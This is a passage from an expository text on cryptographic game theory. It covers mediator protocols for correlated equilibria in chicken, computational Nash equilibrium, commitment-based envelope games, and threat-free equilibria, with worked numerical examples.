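Even with unlimited computing power, Player 1 would learn nothing about Player 2's advice beyond what Player 1's own advice implies. If Player 1 is advised to swerve, for example, two pairs on the list fit that advice, and the fresh code looks the same whichever pair it came from. Only the encryption hides Player 1's advice from Player 2. With unlimited computing power, Player 2 could decrypt the list and dare whenever both players were advised to swerve.

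These four steps are enough if both players follow them, even if they try to learn more than they should. To stop cheating, Dodis and colleagues add *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince the other player that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Player 1 proves that the encrypted list is a shuffled version of the public one, and Player 2 proves that the returned code comes from the list.

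They also simplify the ending. Player 1 reveals the second halves of all the pairs in shuffled order, along with the random numbers used to encrypt them, and Player 2 checks the one that matters. In chicken, Player 2 sees one "dare" and two "swerves". If Player 2's advice is to swerve, either "swerve" could be the one paired with "dare", so Player 1's advice stays hidden. The protocol takes five messages and, for a list of m pairs, about 1.5·m·n blinding operations, or 576 for chicken with n = 128.

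### When a player cheats

Cryptographic protocols usually stop once a player detects cheating, but here both players still have to choose a move. Dodis and colleagues have the honest player respond to cheating, which includes quitting early, with the move that holds the cheater to their *minimax level*, the lowest payoff that one player can force on another. In chicken, the honest player dares, which leaves the cheater with a payoff of at most 1. Nash equilibrium does not require the punisher to want to carry out the punishment, so the threat may be empty. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen prove in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that for some games no protocol can avoid such empty threats.

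The punishment has to deter a player who already knows their advice, because Player 1 learns it in step 3, before Player 2 does, and could quit whenever it is unwelcome. In a correlated equilibrium, however, Player 1 never gains by quitting. Given Player 1's advice, Player 2's move follows some probability distribution, and obeying is a best reply to that distribution. A best reply to any distribution earns at least the minimax level, which is what the best reply earns against the most damaging distribution. In chicken, a player told to swerve expects 2.5 from obeying and at most 1 from quitting.

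### The ideal game and the simulator

The remaining danger is that a player learns or influences more than the mediator would allow. Cryptographers rule this out by comparing an *ideal game*, in which a trusted party performs the computation, with a *real game*, in which the players run the protocol instead. According to Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, a protocol is secure if anything an adversary can bring about in the real game could also be brought about by some adversary in the ideal game, called the *simulator*.

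In the ideal game for chicken, the mediator hands out the advice, but a deviating player may hear their own advice first and then tell the mediator to stop. The other player then receives the word "abort" instead of advice. The ideal game must allow this because a player can always quit the real protocol. Security requires that every PPT deviation in the real game have a simulator in the ideal game such that the pair of outputs from the deviating player and the honest player is computationally indistinguishable between the two games. The deviating player's output can include everything that player has seen.

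Suppose Player 2 follows the four steps but also runs a program that tries to deduce Player 1's advice from the encrypted list. The simulator takes Player 2's place in the ideal game.

1. It receives Player 2's advice b from the mediator.
2. It creates its own keys and encrypts six zeros in place of the shuffled list.
3. It runs Player 2's program on this fake list. Since the simulator supplies the program's random coins, it knows β.
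4. It sends the program b + β, just as Player 1 would have done, and makes whatever move the program chooses.

The fake list contains no information, so in the ideal game the program's only information about Player 1's advice is what b implies. If the program did noticeably better in the real game, it could be used to distinguish encryptions of the real list from encryptions of zeros, which the encryption prevents. Handling a program that breaks the rules requires a more elaborate simulator, which uses the zero-knowledge proofs to determine which pair the program picked.

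### From a secure protocol to an equilibrium

The equilibrium proof is short once every deviation has a simulator. Suppose Player 1 uses an arbitrary PPT deviation in the real game while Player 2 follows the protocol.

1. Security provides a simulator in the ideal game. The pair consisting of Player 1's move and Player 2's output (swerve, dare or "abort") is indistinguishable between the two games.
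2. The transfer of payoffs enters here. Player 1's payoff depends only on this pair, with "abort" counted as Player 2 daring. A table with six entries gives the payoff, so it is easy to compute and bounded, and Player 1's expected payoffs in the two games differ only negligibly.
3. In the ideal game, stopping the mediator never earns more than obeying. A simulator that never stops the mediator therefore does at least as well.
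4. Such a simulator merely hears advice and chooses a move. Since the advice is a correlated equilibrium, it earns at most 10/3 on average.

The deviating player therefore earns at most 10/3 plus a negligible amount. Steps 3 and 4 would hold even if the player had unlimited computing power, so only the first two steps rely on cryptography.

Halpern and colleagues use the same kind of argument for cryptographic games in general. If a computational game represents a finite game, every Nash equilibrium of the finite game corresponds to a computational Nash equilibrium of the computational game. This gives a sufficient condition for such equilibria to exist, which Katz had posed as an open problem.

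The converse fails because a cryptographic game can have additional equilibria. Suppose Player 1 seals a bit in an envelope, Player 2 names a bit, and both earn 1 if the bits match and 0 otherwise. If Player 1 picks the bit by flipping a fair coin, the bits match only half the time. But if a commitment scheme replaces the envelope, Player 1 can commit to a random bit using a key that Player 2 already knows. Player 2 can then read the bit and name it, so the bits always match. No strategies in the envelope game produce random bits that always match.

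### Public coins and private advice

In chicken, the players can get an expected payoff of 3 each with simpler tools, because a public coin shows both players the same result. In the version by Halpern and colleagues, Player 1 commits to a random bit, Player 2 announces a random bit, and Player 1 opens the commitment. If the bits match, one player dares and the other swerves. If they differ, the players switch roles. If Player 1 refuses to open the commitment, Player 2 dares and Player 1 swerves, so Player 1 earns 1, the same as for losing the coin toss.

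The step from 3 to 10/3 requires advice that differs between the players and stays private. Hubáček and Yeo (2026), in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, note that a protocol for interesting classes of correlated equilibria would also provide *oblivious transfer*. In oblivious transfer, a sender offers several messages and a receiver obtains one of them. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the others. Oblivious transfer is enough to build secure protocols for any two-party computation, so implementing these equilibria is at least as hard as secure two-party computation in general.

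Hubáček and Yeo avoid private advice by adding deposits. Players pay money into a smart contract, a publicly readable program on a blockchain, which publicly draws a recommended move for each of them. After the game, each player reports whether the other obeyed, and the contract destroys the deposit of anyone reported for disobeying. In a version of chicken where each player earns 6 if both swerve, the contract can recommend that both swerve every time, whereas the best equal payoff from a correlated equilibrium is 5.25. The method relies on honest reports, but players have only a weak reason to report honestly, since a report affects only the other player's deposit.

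### A race with no equilibrium

A finite game always has a Nash equilibrium, but a computational game may not have a computational one. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, start from a game in which two players each name an integer and the larger integer wins. This game has no equilibrium because a player can always name a larger number. They then build a two-player zero-sum game with short moves and easily computed payoffs, in which running time plays the role of the integer.

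In the nth game, both players receive the same list of about log n puzzles, with logarithms to base 2. The ith puzzle is the value of a one-way function at a random string of i·log n bits, and solving it means finding an input that gives this value. The player who solves more puzzles does better at the other's expense. Searching through all inputs to the ith puzzle takes about 2^(i·log n) = n^i attempts. At n = 1,024, the first puzzle takes about a thousand attempts, the second a million and the third a billion. For each i, some polynomial-time program can therefore solve the ith puzzle, but the number of attempts grows as a higher power of n for later puzzles.

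Suppose two programs were in equilibrium, and both ran in at most n^r steps. If the one-way function is hard enough, neither program has a realistic chance of solving any puzzle from number 60r onwards. A player could then switch to a program that solves the first 60r + 1 puzzles by exhaustive search. That program takes roughly n^(60r+2) steps, which is still polynomial, and beats the opponent almost every time. The player gains about one whole puzzle or more, so allowing negligible gains does not restore the equilibrium. Allowing a fixed gain ε does not restore it either, because the player can solve still more puzzles.

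The proof assumes one-way functions that are harder to invert than ordinary ones. For inputs of k bits, no program running in 2^(k/30) steps may invert the function with probability 2^(-k/10) or more. Ordinary one-way functions are only guaranteed to resist programs whose running time is polynomial in k. That guarantee is too weak here because k is only i·log n, so a program that takes n^r steps runs in time exponential in k.

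Without limits on computing power, the game has an obvious equilibrium in which both players solve every puzzle. The theorem about games that represent a finite game does not apply, because the number of puzzles grows with n.

Limiting both players to the same fixed number of steps, T, does not guarantee an equilibrium either. Suppose they play matching pennies and then print as many characters as their remaining steps allow, with a bonus of 1 for the longer printout. If flipping a coin takes a step, a player who flips one can do better by always making the pick that is the best reply to the opponent and printing an extra character. But if neither player flips, one of them can gain by changing their pick.

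### Coordinated punishment in repeated games

In other games, limits on computing power make an equilibrium easier to find. The *folk theorem* says that players who repeat a game forever can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs that some joint way of playing produces, as long as every player gets more than their minimax level. They do this by following a fixed plan and punishing anyone who departs from it. Littman and Stone gave an efficient method for finding such an equilibrium when there are two players.

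Borgs and colleagues showed that the problem is harder with three or more players. They turned any one-shot game into a repeated game with one extra player, so that any approximate equilibrium of the repeated game yields one of the original game. Finding an approximate equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-hard, which suggests that no polynomial-time method exists.

In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) accept this proof but change two of its assumptions. They count only polynomial-time deviations, whereas Borgs and colleagues allowed deviations of any complexity. They also let players remember private information, such as coin flips and keys, from one round to the next. If public-key encryption exists, an approximate equilibrium can then be found in polynomial time for any fixed number of players. Memory alone would not be enough, because an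 unbounded deviator could reconstruct the other players' secrets.

The strategy has three stages. At first, the players repeat a fixed sequence of moves with the desired average payoffs. If somebody deviates, the others agree on a secret random seed by encoding messages in their moves. For example, one of them can send a public key, and another can reply with an encrypted seed. The deviator sees every move but cannot read the seed. The others then feed the seed into a *pseudorandom function*, whose values look random to anyone without the seed, and use the results to coordinate their punishment. They can compute the best coordinated punishment efficiently with linear programming.

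A small game shows why the punishers need a shared secret. Two punishers and a deviator each pick heads or tails. The deviator earns 0 if the punishers match each other and the deviator picks the opposite side, and earns 1 otherwise. If the punishers flip separate coins, the deviator earns 0 a quarter of the time and ¾ on average, and no other independent choices can lower that average. If the punishers share a secret coin, they always match, and the deviator earns ½ on average. A deviator who could predict the shared coin would copy it and earn 1 every time.

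The deviator may do well while the others are still exchanging the seed, so the players must be patient enough for those rounds to matter little. Suppose each round counts 0.999999 times as much as the one before, and the exchange takes 1,000 rounds. Those rounds carry about 0.1% of the total weight, so they can add at most about 0.1% of the range of payoffs to the deviator's gain. The equilibrium is therefore approximate. The permitted gain can be as small as 1/n^c for any chosen c, where n is now the number of moves available to a player, but this is still larger than the negligible gain that computational Nash equilibrium would allow.

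## Information sets that only an unbounded player could separate

A deviator who watches the other players exchange an encrypted seed sees every move but still does not know the seed. An ordinary game tree cannot represent this, because in a tree a player either observes a move or has an information set that hides it. The same puzzle arose with the first encrypted card game. *Mental Poker* (Shamir, Rivest and Adleman, 1979) took up Floyd's question of whether people can play a fair game of poker by telephone, and it both proved that they cannot and gave a protocol for doing so. These results are compatible because the proof concerns what the messages determine, while the protocol relies on what the players can work out from them.

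In work first published in 2016, Halpern and colleagues use an ordinary game tree to stand for a sequence of larger games played with real cryptography. The tree shows a small game in which an information set hides the secret move, and they define when the sequence represents that small game.

### The envelope game

Their main example, G, is the sealed-envelope game described earlier, in which Player 1 seals a bit, Player 2 guesses it, and Player 1 opens or destroys the envelope. Player 1 earns 1 if the envelope is opened and the guess was wrong, and −1 otherwise. Player 2 earns the opposite. The game has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 endings.

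When Player 2 moves, the two possible histories, "0 sealed" and "1 sealed", lie in the same information set. A strategy for Player 2 is therefore a probability of guessing 1, which cannot depend on the sealed bit. In equilibrium, Player 1 seals the result of a fair coin flip and opens the envelope whenever the guess is wrong, while Player 2 guesses by flipping a fair coin. Each player's expected payoff is 0.

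### A commitment in place of the envelope

In the larger game G_n, Player 1 sends a commitment string of n bits, Player 2 names a bit, and Player 1 sends a key of n − 1 bits. The right key opens the envelope, and any other key destroys it. The table shows the standard construction at n = 3, with an arbitrary permutation f and bit h. The table is too small to keep anything secret, but it shows what each string represents.

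| Key x | f(x) | h(x) | Commitment to 0 | Commitment to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| 01 | 00 | 1 | 001 | 000 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 111 | 110 |
| 11 | 01 | 0 | 010 | 011 |

Every three-bit string is a commitment to exactly one bit. With eight strings, two guesses and four keys, G_3 has 64 endings. In general, G_n has 2^(2n) endings, which is about 10^77 at n = 128.

In the game tree of G_n, commitments to 0 and to 1 lie in different information sets, because Player 2 sees the string and the string determines the bit. A Player 2 with unlimited computing power looks up 111, names 0 and wins every time. Each G_n by itself is therefore worth −1 to Player 1, even though G is worth 0.

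An efficient Player 2 cannot use the difference between the strings. Ribeiro, in *A first look at cryptography beyond encryption*, proves this by turning a good guesser into a predictor of the hard-core bit. Suppose some program for Player 2 guesses a random committed bit correctly with probability ½ + δ. The predictor receives f(x) and has to work out h(x):

1. It flips a coin a and writes a after f(x). The result is a commitment string for some random bit.
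2. It gives the string to Player 2's program, which guesses a bit g.
3. It outputs a if g = 0, and the opposite of a if g = 1.

The committed bit is 0 if a equals h(x) and 1 otherwise, so the predictor is right exactly when Player 2's guess is right. For example, if x = 10, f(x) = 11 and a = 1, the string is 111. A correct guess of 0 makes the predictor output 1, which is h(10). A program that earned Player 2 an average of 0.02 per game would guess right 51% of the time, and so would the predictor. Since no PPT procedure predicts h(x) with a non-negligible advantage, Player 2's expected payoff against an honest commitment to a random bit can exceed 0 by at most a negligible amount.

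### When large games represent a small one

The sequence G_1, G_2, … has to be a computational game, so PPT procedures must be able to compute payoffs, check whether a sequence of moves is legal, and determine whose turn it is. A strategy is a single PPT program for all n. At each move, the program receives 1^n and the player's view, including the random coins it has used so far. Player 1 needs those coins because opening the envelope requires the key drawn at the start. Halpern and colleagues treat this memory as part of perfect recall.

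The games represent G if they have the same players as G and if there are two suitable maps. One map, φ_n, sends every history of G_n to the history of G that it stands for. The other, F, sends every strategy σ_i in G to a program F(σ_i) that carries it out in all the larger games. Write out(σ) for the outcome distribution of a profile σ in G. Write out_n(M) for the distribution over endings of G that results from playing the programs M in G_n and applying φ_n. The maps must meet these conditions:

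- *Structure*: φ_n reaches every history of G, keeps the number of moves and the player whose turn it is, and sends the beginning of a history to the beginning of its image. If two histories share an information set in G_n, their images share one in G, and any given move stands for the same action after both.
- *Payoffs*: u_i(w) = u_i(φ_n(w)) for every player i and every terminal history w of G_n.
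- *Strategies*: for every profile σ, the statistical distance between out_n(F(σ)) and out(σ) is negligible. A player running F(σ_i) can also efficiently work out which action of G each of its moves stands for.
- *Deviations*: for every profile σ, every player i and every PPT program M′ for that player, there is a sequence σ′_1, σ′_2, … of strategies in G such that out_n(M′, F(σ_−i)) and out(σ′_n, σ_−i) are computationally indistinguishable.

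In the envelope game, φ_3 maps the history (111, 1, 10) to "0 sealed, 1 guessed, opened", where Player 1 earns 1. It maps (111, 1, 11), which ends with a wrong key, to "0 sealed, 1 guessed, destroyed", where Player 1 earns −1. Perfect binding makes φ_n well defined because each string commits to only one bit. Nobody has to compute φ_n during play, and an efficient Player 2 could not compute it before the envelope is open.

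The condition on structure requires histories that share an information set in G_n to share one in G. Histories that share an information set in G may still be in different ones in G_n, as the commitments to 0 and to 1 show.

F turns "seal b" into drawing a random key and sending the matching string, "open" into sending the key, and "destroy" into sending the key with its last bit flipped. It leaves Player 2's guesses unchanged. The condition on strategies allows a small error because fair coins can produce some probabilities only approximately. The requirement that players understand their own moves excludes some programs from serving as F(σ_1). For example, every string is valid in the standard construction, so Player 1 could commit to a random bit by sending n coin flips, but would then not know the bit or be able to open the envelope.

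Deviations need a sequence of strategies because a program can behave differently at different n. For example, Player 1 could commit to 0 at even n and to 1 at odd n. No single strategy in G matches this program, but the sequence that alternates between "seal 0" and "seal 1" does.

Any program for Player 1 sends a commitment to 1 with some probability at each n, then opens with some probability after each combination of bit and guess. The matching σ′_n copies these probabilities exactly, which requires no assumption about hard problems. Player 2 is harder to match because in G_n a program's guess may depend on the string. In this case, σ′_n guesses 1 with the same overall probability as the program. If the endings in the two games were distinguishable, the program would have to guess 1 with noticeably different probabilities after commitments to 0 and after commitments to 1. It could then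 be used to distinguish the two kinds of commitment, which contradicts hiding.

The condition covers one deviating player at a time. Halpern and colleagues don't require every profile of programs in G_n to match something in G, because players have more ways to coordinate in the larger games.

### Why views within an information set must look alike

Halpern and colleagues prove that commitments to 0 and to 1 must look the same to Player 2, which the definition implies but doesn't state directly. Let s and s′ be two histories in the same information set of G, and let σ be a profile that reaches both with positive probability. When the players run F(σ), the mover's views at histories that stand for s are computationally indistinguishable from those at histories that stand for s′. If the information set contains more than two histories, the same holds for each one compared with all the others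 together.

The proof uses a distinguisher to construct a deviation. Suppose a PPT distinguisher D could tell the two kinds of view apart. The player could follow F(σ_i) up to this information set, run D on the view, and take one action if D outputs 0 and another if it outputs 1. The player's action probabilities would then depend on whether s or s′ had occurred, but in G they must be the same after both. No sequence of strategies in G could therefore match this program, so the condition on deviations would fail.

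In the envelope game, suppose Player 1 commits to a fair bit and D outputs 1 on 60% of commitments to 1 and on 50% of commitments to 0. If Player 2 guesses whatever D outputs, "1 sealed, 1 guessed" has probability 0.30 and "0 sealed, 1 guessed" has probability 0.25. In G, a Player 2 who guesses 1 with probability q gives both combinations probability q/2. Since 0.30 and 0.25 are 0.05 apart, at least one of them differs from q/2 by 0.025 or more, whatever q is, and a test for that combination has an advantage of at least 0.025. With the maps φ_n and F given above, the commitment game therefore represents G only if the commitments are hiding.

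The step back to G relies on perfect recall, although Halpern and colleagues state the theorem without assuming it. In Bonanno's example, a player forgets whether she chose a or b. She can still use a mixed strategy that always pairs a with c and b with d, so her second choice depends on which history occurred. A program that stores its coin tosses can do the same, and its views at the two histories are easy to tell apart.

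An information set in G can therefore mean either that the player never received the information or that the player received it in a form that no efficient program can read.

### Equilibria carry over from the small game

If the games G_n represent G and σ is a Nash equilibrium of G, then F(σ) is a computational Nash equilibrium of the sequence. To prove it, take any PPT deviation M′ by player i and let σ′_1, σ′_2, … be the matching strategies in G. Then there are negligible functions μ_1 and μ_2 such that

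u_i(M′, F(σ_−i)) ≤ u_i(σ′_n, σ_−i) + μ_1(n)
≤ u_i(σ) + μ_1(n)
≤ u_i(F(σ)) + μ_1(n) + μ_2(n).

The first line holds because the endings are indistinguishable and a fixed table gives their payoffs. The second holds because σ is an equilibrium of G, so none of the strategies σ′_n can beat σ_i. The third holds because F(σ) produces almost exactly the same endings as σ.

In the envelope game, therefore, committing to a fair bit and guessing by coin flip form a computational Nash equilibrium. Player 2 can still gain a negligible amount by trying keys, as in the one-way permutation game.

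The proof uses no cryptography. Cryptography is needed only to show that the larger games represent G, and Halpern and colleagues regard this separation as a main benefit of their approach. Once someone has proved the representation, a game theorist can analyse G alone.

They apply it to games in which the players first run a public lottery over equilibria, as in the coin toss that decides who dares in chicken. Suppose Player 1 should dare a third of the time and Player 2 two thirds of the time. In the small game, Player 1 seals 0, 1 or 2 in an envelope, Player 2 names 0, 1 or 2, and Player 1 opens the envelope. If the sum is divisible by 3, Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves. Otherwise they do the reverse. Player 1's expected payoff is (5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 7/3 and Player 2's is 11/3. If Player 1 destroys the envelope, Player 1 must swerve and earns 1, as in the coin toss.

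The larger games use two commitments, one for each binary digit of the sealed number. Two bits can also encode 3, which φ_n maps to 0, and F turns "seal 0" into committing to 0 or 3 with equal probability. By the hybrid argument, the two commitments together still hide both digits. This game contains both kinds of ignorance. Player 2 has the sealed number in a form it cannot read, while the moves in chicken are simultaneous, so neither player has received any information about the other's move.

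### Equilibria that the small game does not have

The theorem has no converse, as the coordination game described earlier shows. Both players earn 1 if their bits match, and both earn −1 if Player 1 fails to open the envelope. With a real envelope, the game has only three equilibria: both players choose 0, both choose 1, or each flips a fair coin and they match half the time. A key known to both players lets them always match on a random bit, and none of these equilibria does this.

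The known key could be a string of n − 1 zeros. Player 2 computes the commitments to 0 and to 1 under this key and names the bit whose commitment arrived. Both players then earn 1, the highest payoff in the game, so neither could gain by deviating even with unlimited computing power.

With a real envelope, every pair of strategies produces an outcome distribution at a statistical distance of at least √2 − 1, or about 0.41, from the one the players reach with the known key. Each player earns 1 in this new equilibrium, just as when both always choose 0.

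A known key can also produce new equilibrium payoffs. Suppose opening the envelope gives the payoffs below, with Player 1's listed first, and destroying it gives −1 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2.

| Sealed bit | Player 2 names 0 | Player 2 names 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With a real envelope, Player 1 earns one point more by sealing 1 than by sealing 0, whatever Player 2 names, so in every equilibrium Player 1 seals 1, Player 2 names 1, and both earn 1. With a commitment scheme, Player 1 can commit to 0 using the all-zero key, while Player 2 names 0 on seeing that string and 1 on seeing any other. Player 1 then earns 3. If Player 1 sent a different string, Player 2 would name 1 and Player 1 would earn at most 1. Player 1 also cannot open the original string as 1, because the scheme is binding. Using a known key lets Player 1 move first in public, an advantage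 the envelope game does not allow.

If Player 1 used a known key in the original game, where the players' interests conflict, Player 2 would always guess right and Player 1 would earn −1 instead of the 0 available from a random key.

In *Cryptographically Blinded Games*, Hubáček and Park obtain a correspondence in both directions for a different construction by comparing it with a broader class of equilibria. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a combination of moves from a distribution, and each player must decide, before hearing the mediator's advice, whether to promise to follow it. A player who refuses hears nothing and plays independently. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by refusing when all the others promise. In the coordination game, matching on 0 half the time and on 1 half the time is such an equilibrium, because a player who refuses can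 match only half the time.

Hubáček and Park let the players run a secure protocol that draws their moves in encrypted form, so that they can play the moves without reading them. For every computational coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game, the extended game then has a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs. Conversely, every computational Nash equilibrium of the extended game corresponds to a computational coarse correlated equilibrium of the original.

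### What a player can tell depends on how the others play

The known key changes what Player 2 knows without changing the rules, the tree or the set of possible messages. In the table for n = 3, Player 1 sends the string 111 to seal 0 with the key 10, whether Player 1 drew that key at random or agreed on it beforehand. At realistic lengths, an efficient Player 2 can read the bit only if the key was agreed beforehand.

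In an ordinary game, the information sets are part of the rules. If a strategy profile can reach two histories in the same set, the player there cannot tell which one occurred, even if they know everyone's strategy. In a computational game, a player may be able to read a message only because they know the strategies.

Halpern and colleagues therefore define information relative to the programs in use. They group the histories of G at which a player moves into cells. A grouping is *consistent* with a profile of programs M if, when the players run M, the views that represent one history in a cell are computationally indistinguishable from those that represent the rest of the cell. Histories that M reaches with only negligible probability do not count. The histories "0 sealed" and "1 sealed" can share a cell when Player 1 commits to a fair bit with random keys, but they need separate cells when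 Player 1 uses the all-zero key, because Player 2 then in effect sees the bit. If Player 1 always seals 0, both groupings are consistent, because "1 sealed" never occurs.

Even a key that isn't fixed can give the bit away. If Player 1 draws it from a known list of a million keys, Player 2 can compute f for each one, find the match and read the bit. But if Player 1 generates the key by expanding a random seed with a pseudorandom generator, the commitments still hide the bit from an efficient Player 2, even though there are far fewer than 2^(n−1) possible keys. This is because committing is an efficient procedure, so no efficient program can distinguish commitments made with pseudorandom keys from those made with truly random ones. The number of possible keys therefore matters less than whether an efficient program can exploit the way Player 1 picks them.

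Halpern and colleagues also use consistent groupings to define computational sequential equilibrium, which requires players to play well at every cell, not only those on the expected path.

### Protocols that do not fit the definition

Representation requires every history of G_n to stand for a single history of G, and many commitment schemes violate this. Rotem (2023) describes one such scheme in *Topics in Cryptography*, by Torben Pedersen, which hides the committed number perfectly but binds the sender only computationally. The public parameters are two group elements, g and k, and the commitment to x with random number r is g^r · k^x.

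A toy example uses arithmetic modulo 23, with g = 2 and k = 3. A commitment to 0 with r = 5 is 2^5 = 32, which reduces to 9. A commitment to 1 with r = 8 is 2^8 × 3 = 768, which also reduces to 9. The string 9 can therefore stand for either bit, depending on how the sender opens it, so φ_n has no correct value for it. To open it both ways, a sender must know that 3 is the eighth power of 2 modulo 23. Finding such an exponent is easy here, but cryptographers assume that it is infeasible in suitable large groups.

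Other protocols fail for different reasons. In some schemes, certain strings are not commitments to anything, and recognising them may be hard. Many protocols also need several messages for a single action of the small game, but φ_n must preserve the number of moves. For example, Dodis and colleagues use a five-message protocol to draw one pair of recommendations in chicken. Psomas and colleagues object that the definition covers only a very restricted class of games.

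Halpern and colleagues suggest mapping a history together with the players' views, instead of the history alone. An ordinary sender's view would show which bit the string 9 represents, because it contains the bit and the random number. The view of a sender who knows the exponent would not, because that sender can wait for Player 2's guess before choosing which bit to reveal.

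## Threats and behaviour off the expected path

Two strategy profiles can lead to the same outcome even if only one is an equilibrium, as in Bonanno's tree. Even the equilibrium may depend on an empty threat. In the two games below, Player 1 either stops or continues. If Player 1 continues, Player 2 chooses left or right. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff first.

| Moves | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
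| Stop | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Continue, left | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Continue, right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Player 1 stops in game A, the outcome is the same whether Player 2 plans to go left or right. If Player 2 plans to go right, the profile is a Nash equilibrium, because continuing would lower Player 1's payoff from 2 to 0. If Player 2 plans to go left, the profile is not an equilibrium, because Player 1 could earn 3 by continuing. The equilibrium therefore depends on a threat that Player 2 has no reason to carry out, since once Player 1 has continued, Player 2 earns 1 by going left and 0 by going right.

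Comparing outcomes does not reveal the threat, even if players sometimes deviate by accident. If Player 1 continues by mistake with probability 2^-n, the statistical distance between the two profiles' outcome distributions is 2^-n, so even an observer with unlimited computing power has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart.

Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those that play never reaches. In game A, the only such equilibrium is for Player 1 to continue and Player 2 to go left.

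### Why subgame perfection rejects sensible protocols

Gradwohl and colleagues show that subgame perfection fails as a requirement when players have limited computing power. In their one-way permutation game, where Player 2 must recover x from f(x), random play by both is a computational Nash equilibrium. But for every message y there is a program that prints the right answer, because that answer is n fixed bits. At the history y this program wins, while a random guess almost always loses. Every efficient strategy for Player 2 is therefore far from optimal at almost every history, so subgame perfection would reject them all.

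The limit on running time restricts what one program can do across all 2^n messages, but for any particular message, some program within the limit can still take any given action. Gradwohl and colleagues therefore assume that players choose their programs before the game starts and cannot change them later.

A weaker requirement would be that, compared with any one rival program, the prescribed program does at least as well at nearly all the histories that arise in play. Random play in the one-way permutation game meets this requirement, but so do empty threats. Gradwohl and colleagues show this by adding a rule to the game. Each player earns 2 if both send the string of n zeros, and −2 if only one does. Otherwise the original payoffs apply.

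Suppose both players choose at random among the other strings. Player 1 then earns almost 1, and would earn −2 by sending zeros if Player 2 still replied with one of those strings. But if Player 2 receives zeros, it earns 2 by replying with zeros and −2 by doing anything else. Player 1 should therefore send zeros and expect zeros back. The weaker requirement doesn't account for this because Player 1 never sends zeros when both players follow the profile.

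### Threat-free equilibrium

Gradwohl and colleagues instead define an empty threat directly. A player *faces a threat* at a history if deviating from the prescribed move would raise that player's expected payoff, provided nobody faces a threat in the play that follows either move. The definition refers to itself, but it can be applied backwards from the last move, because no play follows that move. A *threat-free Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces a threat at any history.

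In the earlier profile, Player 1 stops and Player 2 plans to go right. If Player 1 continued instead, Player 2's only reasonable reply would be to go left. Player 1 therefore faces a threat in game A, where continuing would raise their payoff from 2 to 3, but not in game B, where it would lower the payoff from 2 to 1. The profile is threat-free in game B, but it is not subgame-perfect because going right would be a mistake for Player 2. In ordinary games, every threat-free equilibrium has the same outcome distribution as some subgame-perfect one. In game B, that is the equilibrium in which Player 1 stops and Player 2 plans to go left.

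Cryptography depends on this tolerance for harmless mistakes. A Player 2 who fails to invert f plays badly, but the failure benefits Player 1 and gives Player 1 no reason to deviate.

For protocols, Gradwohl and colleagues allow gains of up to ε and look for threats over a whole round instead of at single histories. Checking each history separately could miss small gains that add up. Suppose ε = 0.01 and a player could gain 1 at each of 1,000 equally likely histories. Each history adds only 0.001 to the expected payoff, which is below ε, but together they add 1.

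They also restrict the programs available at each n and ε to those that break the protocol's cryptography at that n with an advantage of at most ε. A program that stores the answers for n = 500 is therefore excluded at n = 500, but it can be admitted at larger n, where the stored answers are useless. With ε = 1/n^c, every PPT program must be admitted once n is large enough. A pair of programs is a *computational threat-free Nash equilibrium* if it is a threat-free equilibrium, up to gains of ε, at every n and ε for which both programs are admitted.

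In a zero-sum game, every approximate Nash equilibrium is threat-free to the same degree of approximation. This follows from a more general theorem, which requires that no available profile is better for both players and that neither player can harm the other by more than ε by deviating alone. Zero-sum equilibria meet both conditions because the players cannot both gain, and a player who harms the other by deviating gains the same amount, which is at most ε in an approximate equilibrium. Random play is therefore threat-free in the original one-way permutation game. In the modified game, random play after a message of zeros is not threat-free, but sending zeros and replying with zeros is.

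The definition covers two players who take turns and see every message. Gradwohl and colleagues extend it to simultaneous moves only at the end of the game. They leave general simultaneous moves and games with more than two players as open problems.

### Punishing a player who quits

If a player quits the mediator protocol of Dodis and colleagues, the honest player holds the quitter to the minimax payoff. This threat is credible in chicken because the honest player earns 5 by daring when the quitter swerves.

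If the players have a third move, ramming, then a player who rams earns −2 whatever the other does, and the other earns −1 unless they ram too. Each player's minimax level is now −1, so the protocol requires the honest player to ram anyone who quits. But ramming is always worse for the honest player than swerving, which earns at least −1. The threat is therefore not credible, and a player who receives unwelcome advice may quit in the hope of reaching a better equilibrium.

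Gradwohl and colleagues replace the minimax punishment with the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the quitter. Here the quitter swerves and gets 1, while the honest player dares and gets 5. Because the punishment is an equilibrium, neither player gains by deviating alone.

Their protocol applies to public lotteries over Nash equilibria. The players select one of 2^k listed equilibria by running k commitment-based coin tosses in parallel. The proof requires that no other lottery over the listed equilibria be better for both players. In chicken, a fair lottery over the two equilibria in which one player dares and the other swerves gives each player 3 and meets this condition. A lottery that selects the mixed equilibrium half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time gives each player 2.75. The theorem does not cover this second lottery, because both players would do better under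 the fair one.

Hubáček and colleagues extend the definition to private advice and identify exactly which correlated equilibria require no empty threats. After every recommendation, a player must expect at least as much from obeying as that player's worst Nash equilibrium gives. They call these equilibria *Nash equilibrium punishable*. The equilibrium in chicken that gives each player 10/3 qualifies, because a player told to swerve expects 2.5 and the worst Nash equilibrium gives 1.

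A different addition to chicken shows how this can fail. Suppose each player may also stay at home. If both do, each earns 3, and if only one does, each earns 2. The game has three Nash equilibria:

- Both stay at home and earn 3.
- Each flips a coin between swerving and daring and expects 2.5.
- Each chooses among all three moves with equal probability and expects 7/3.

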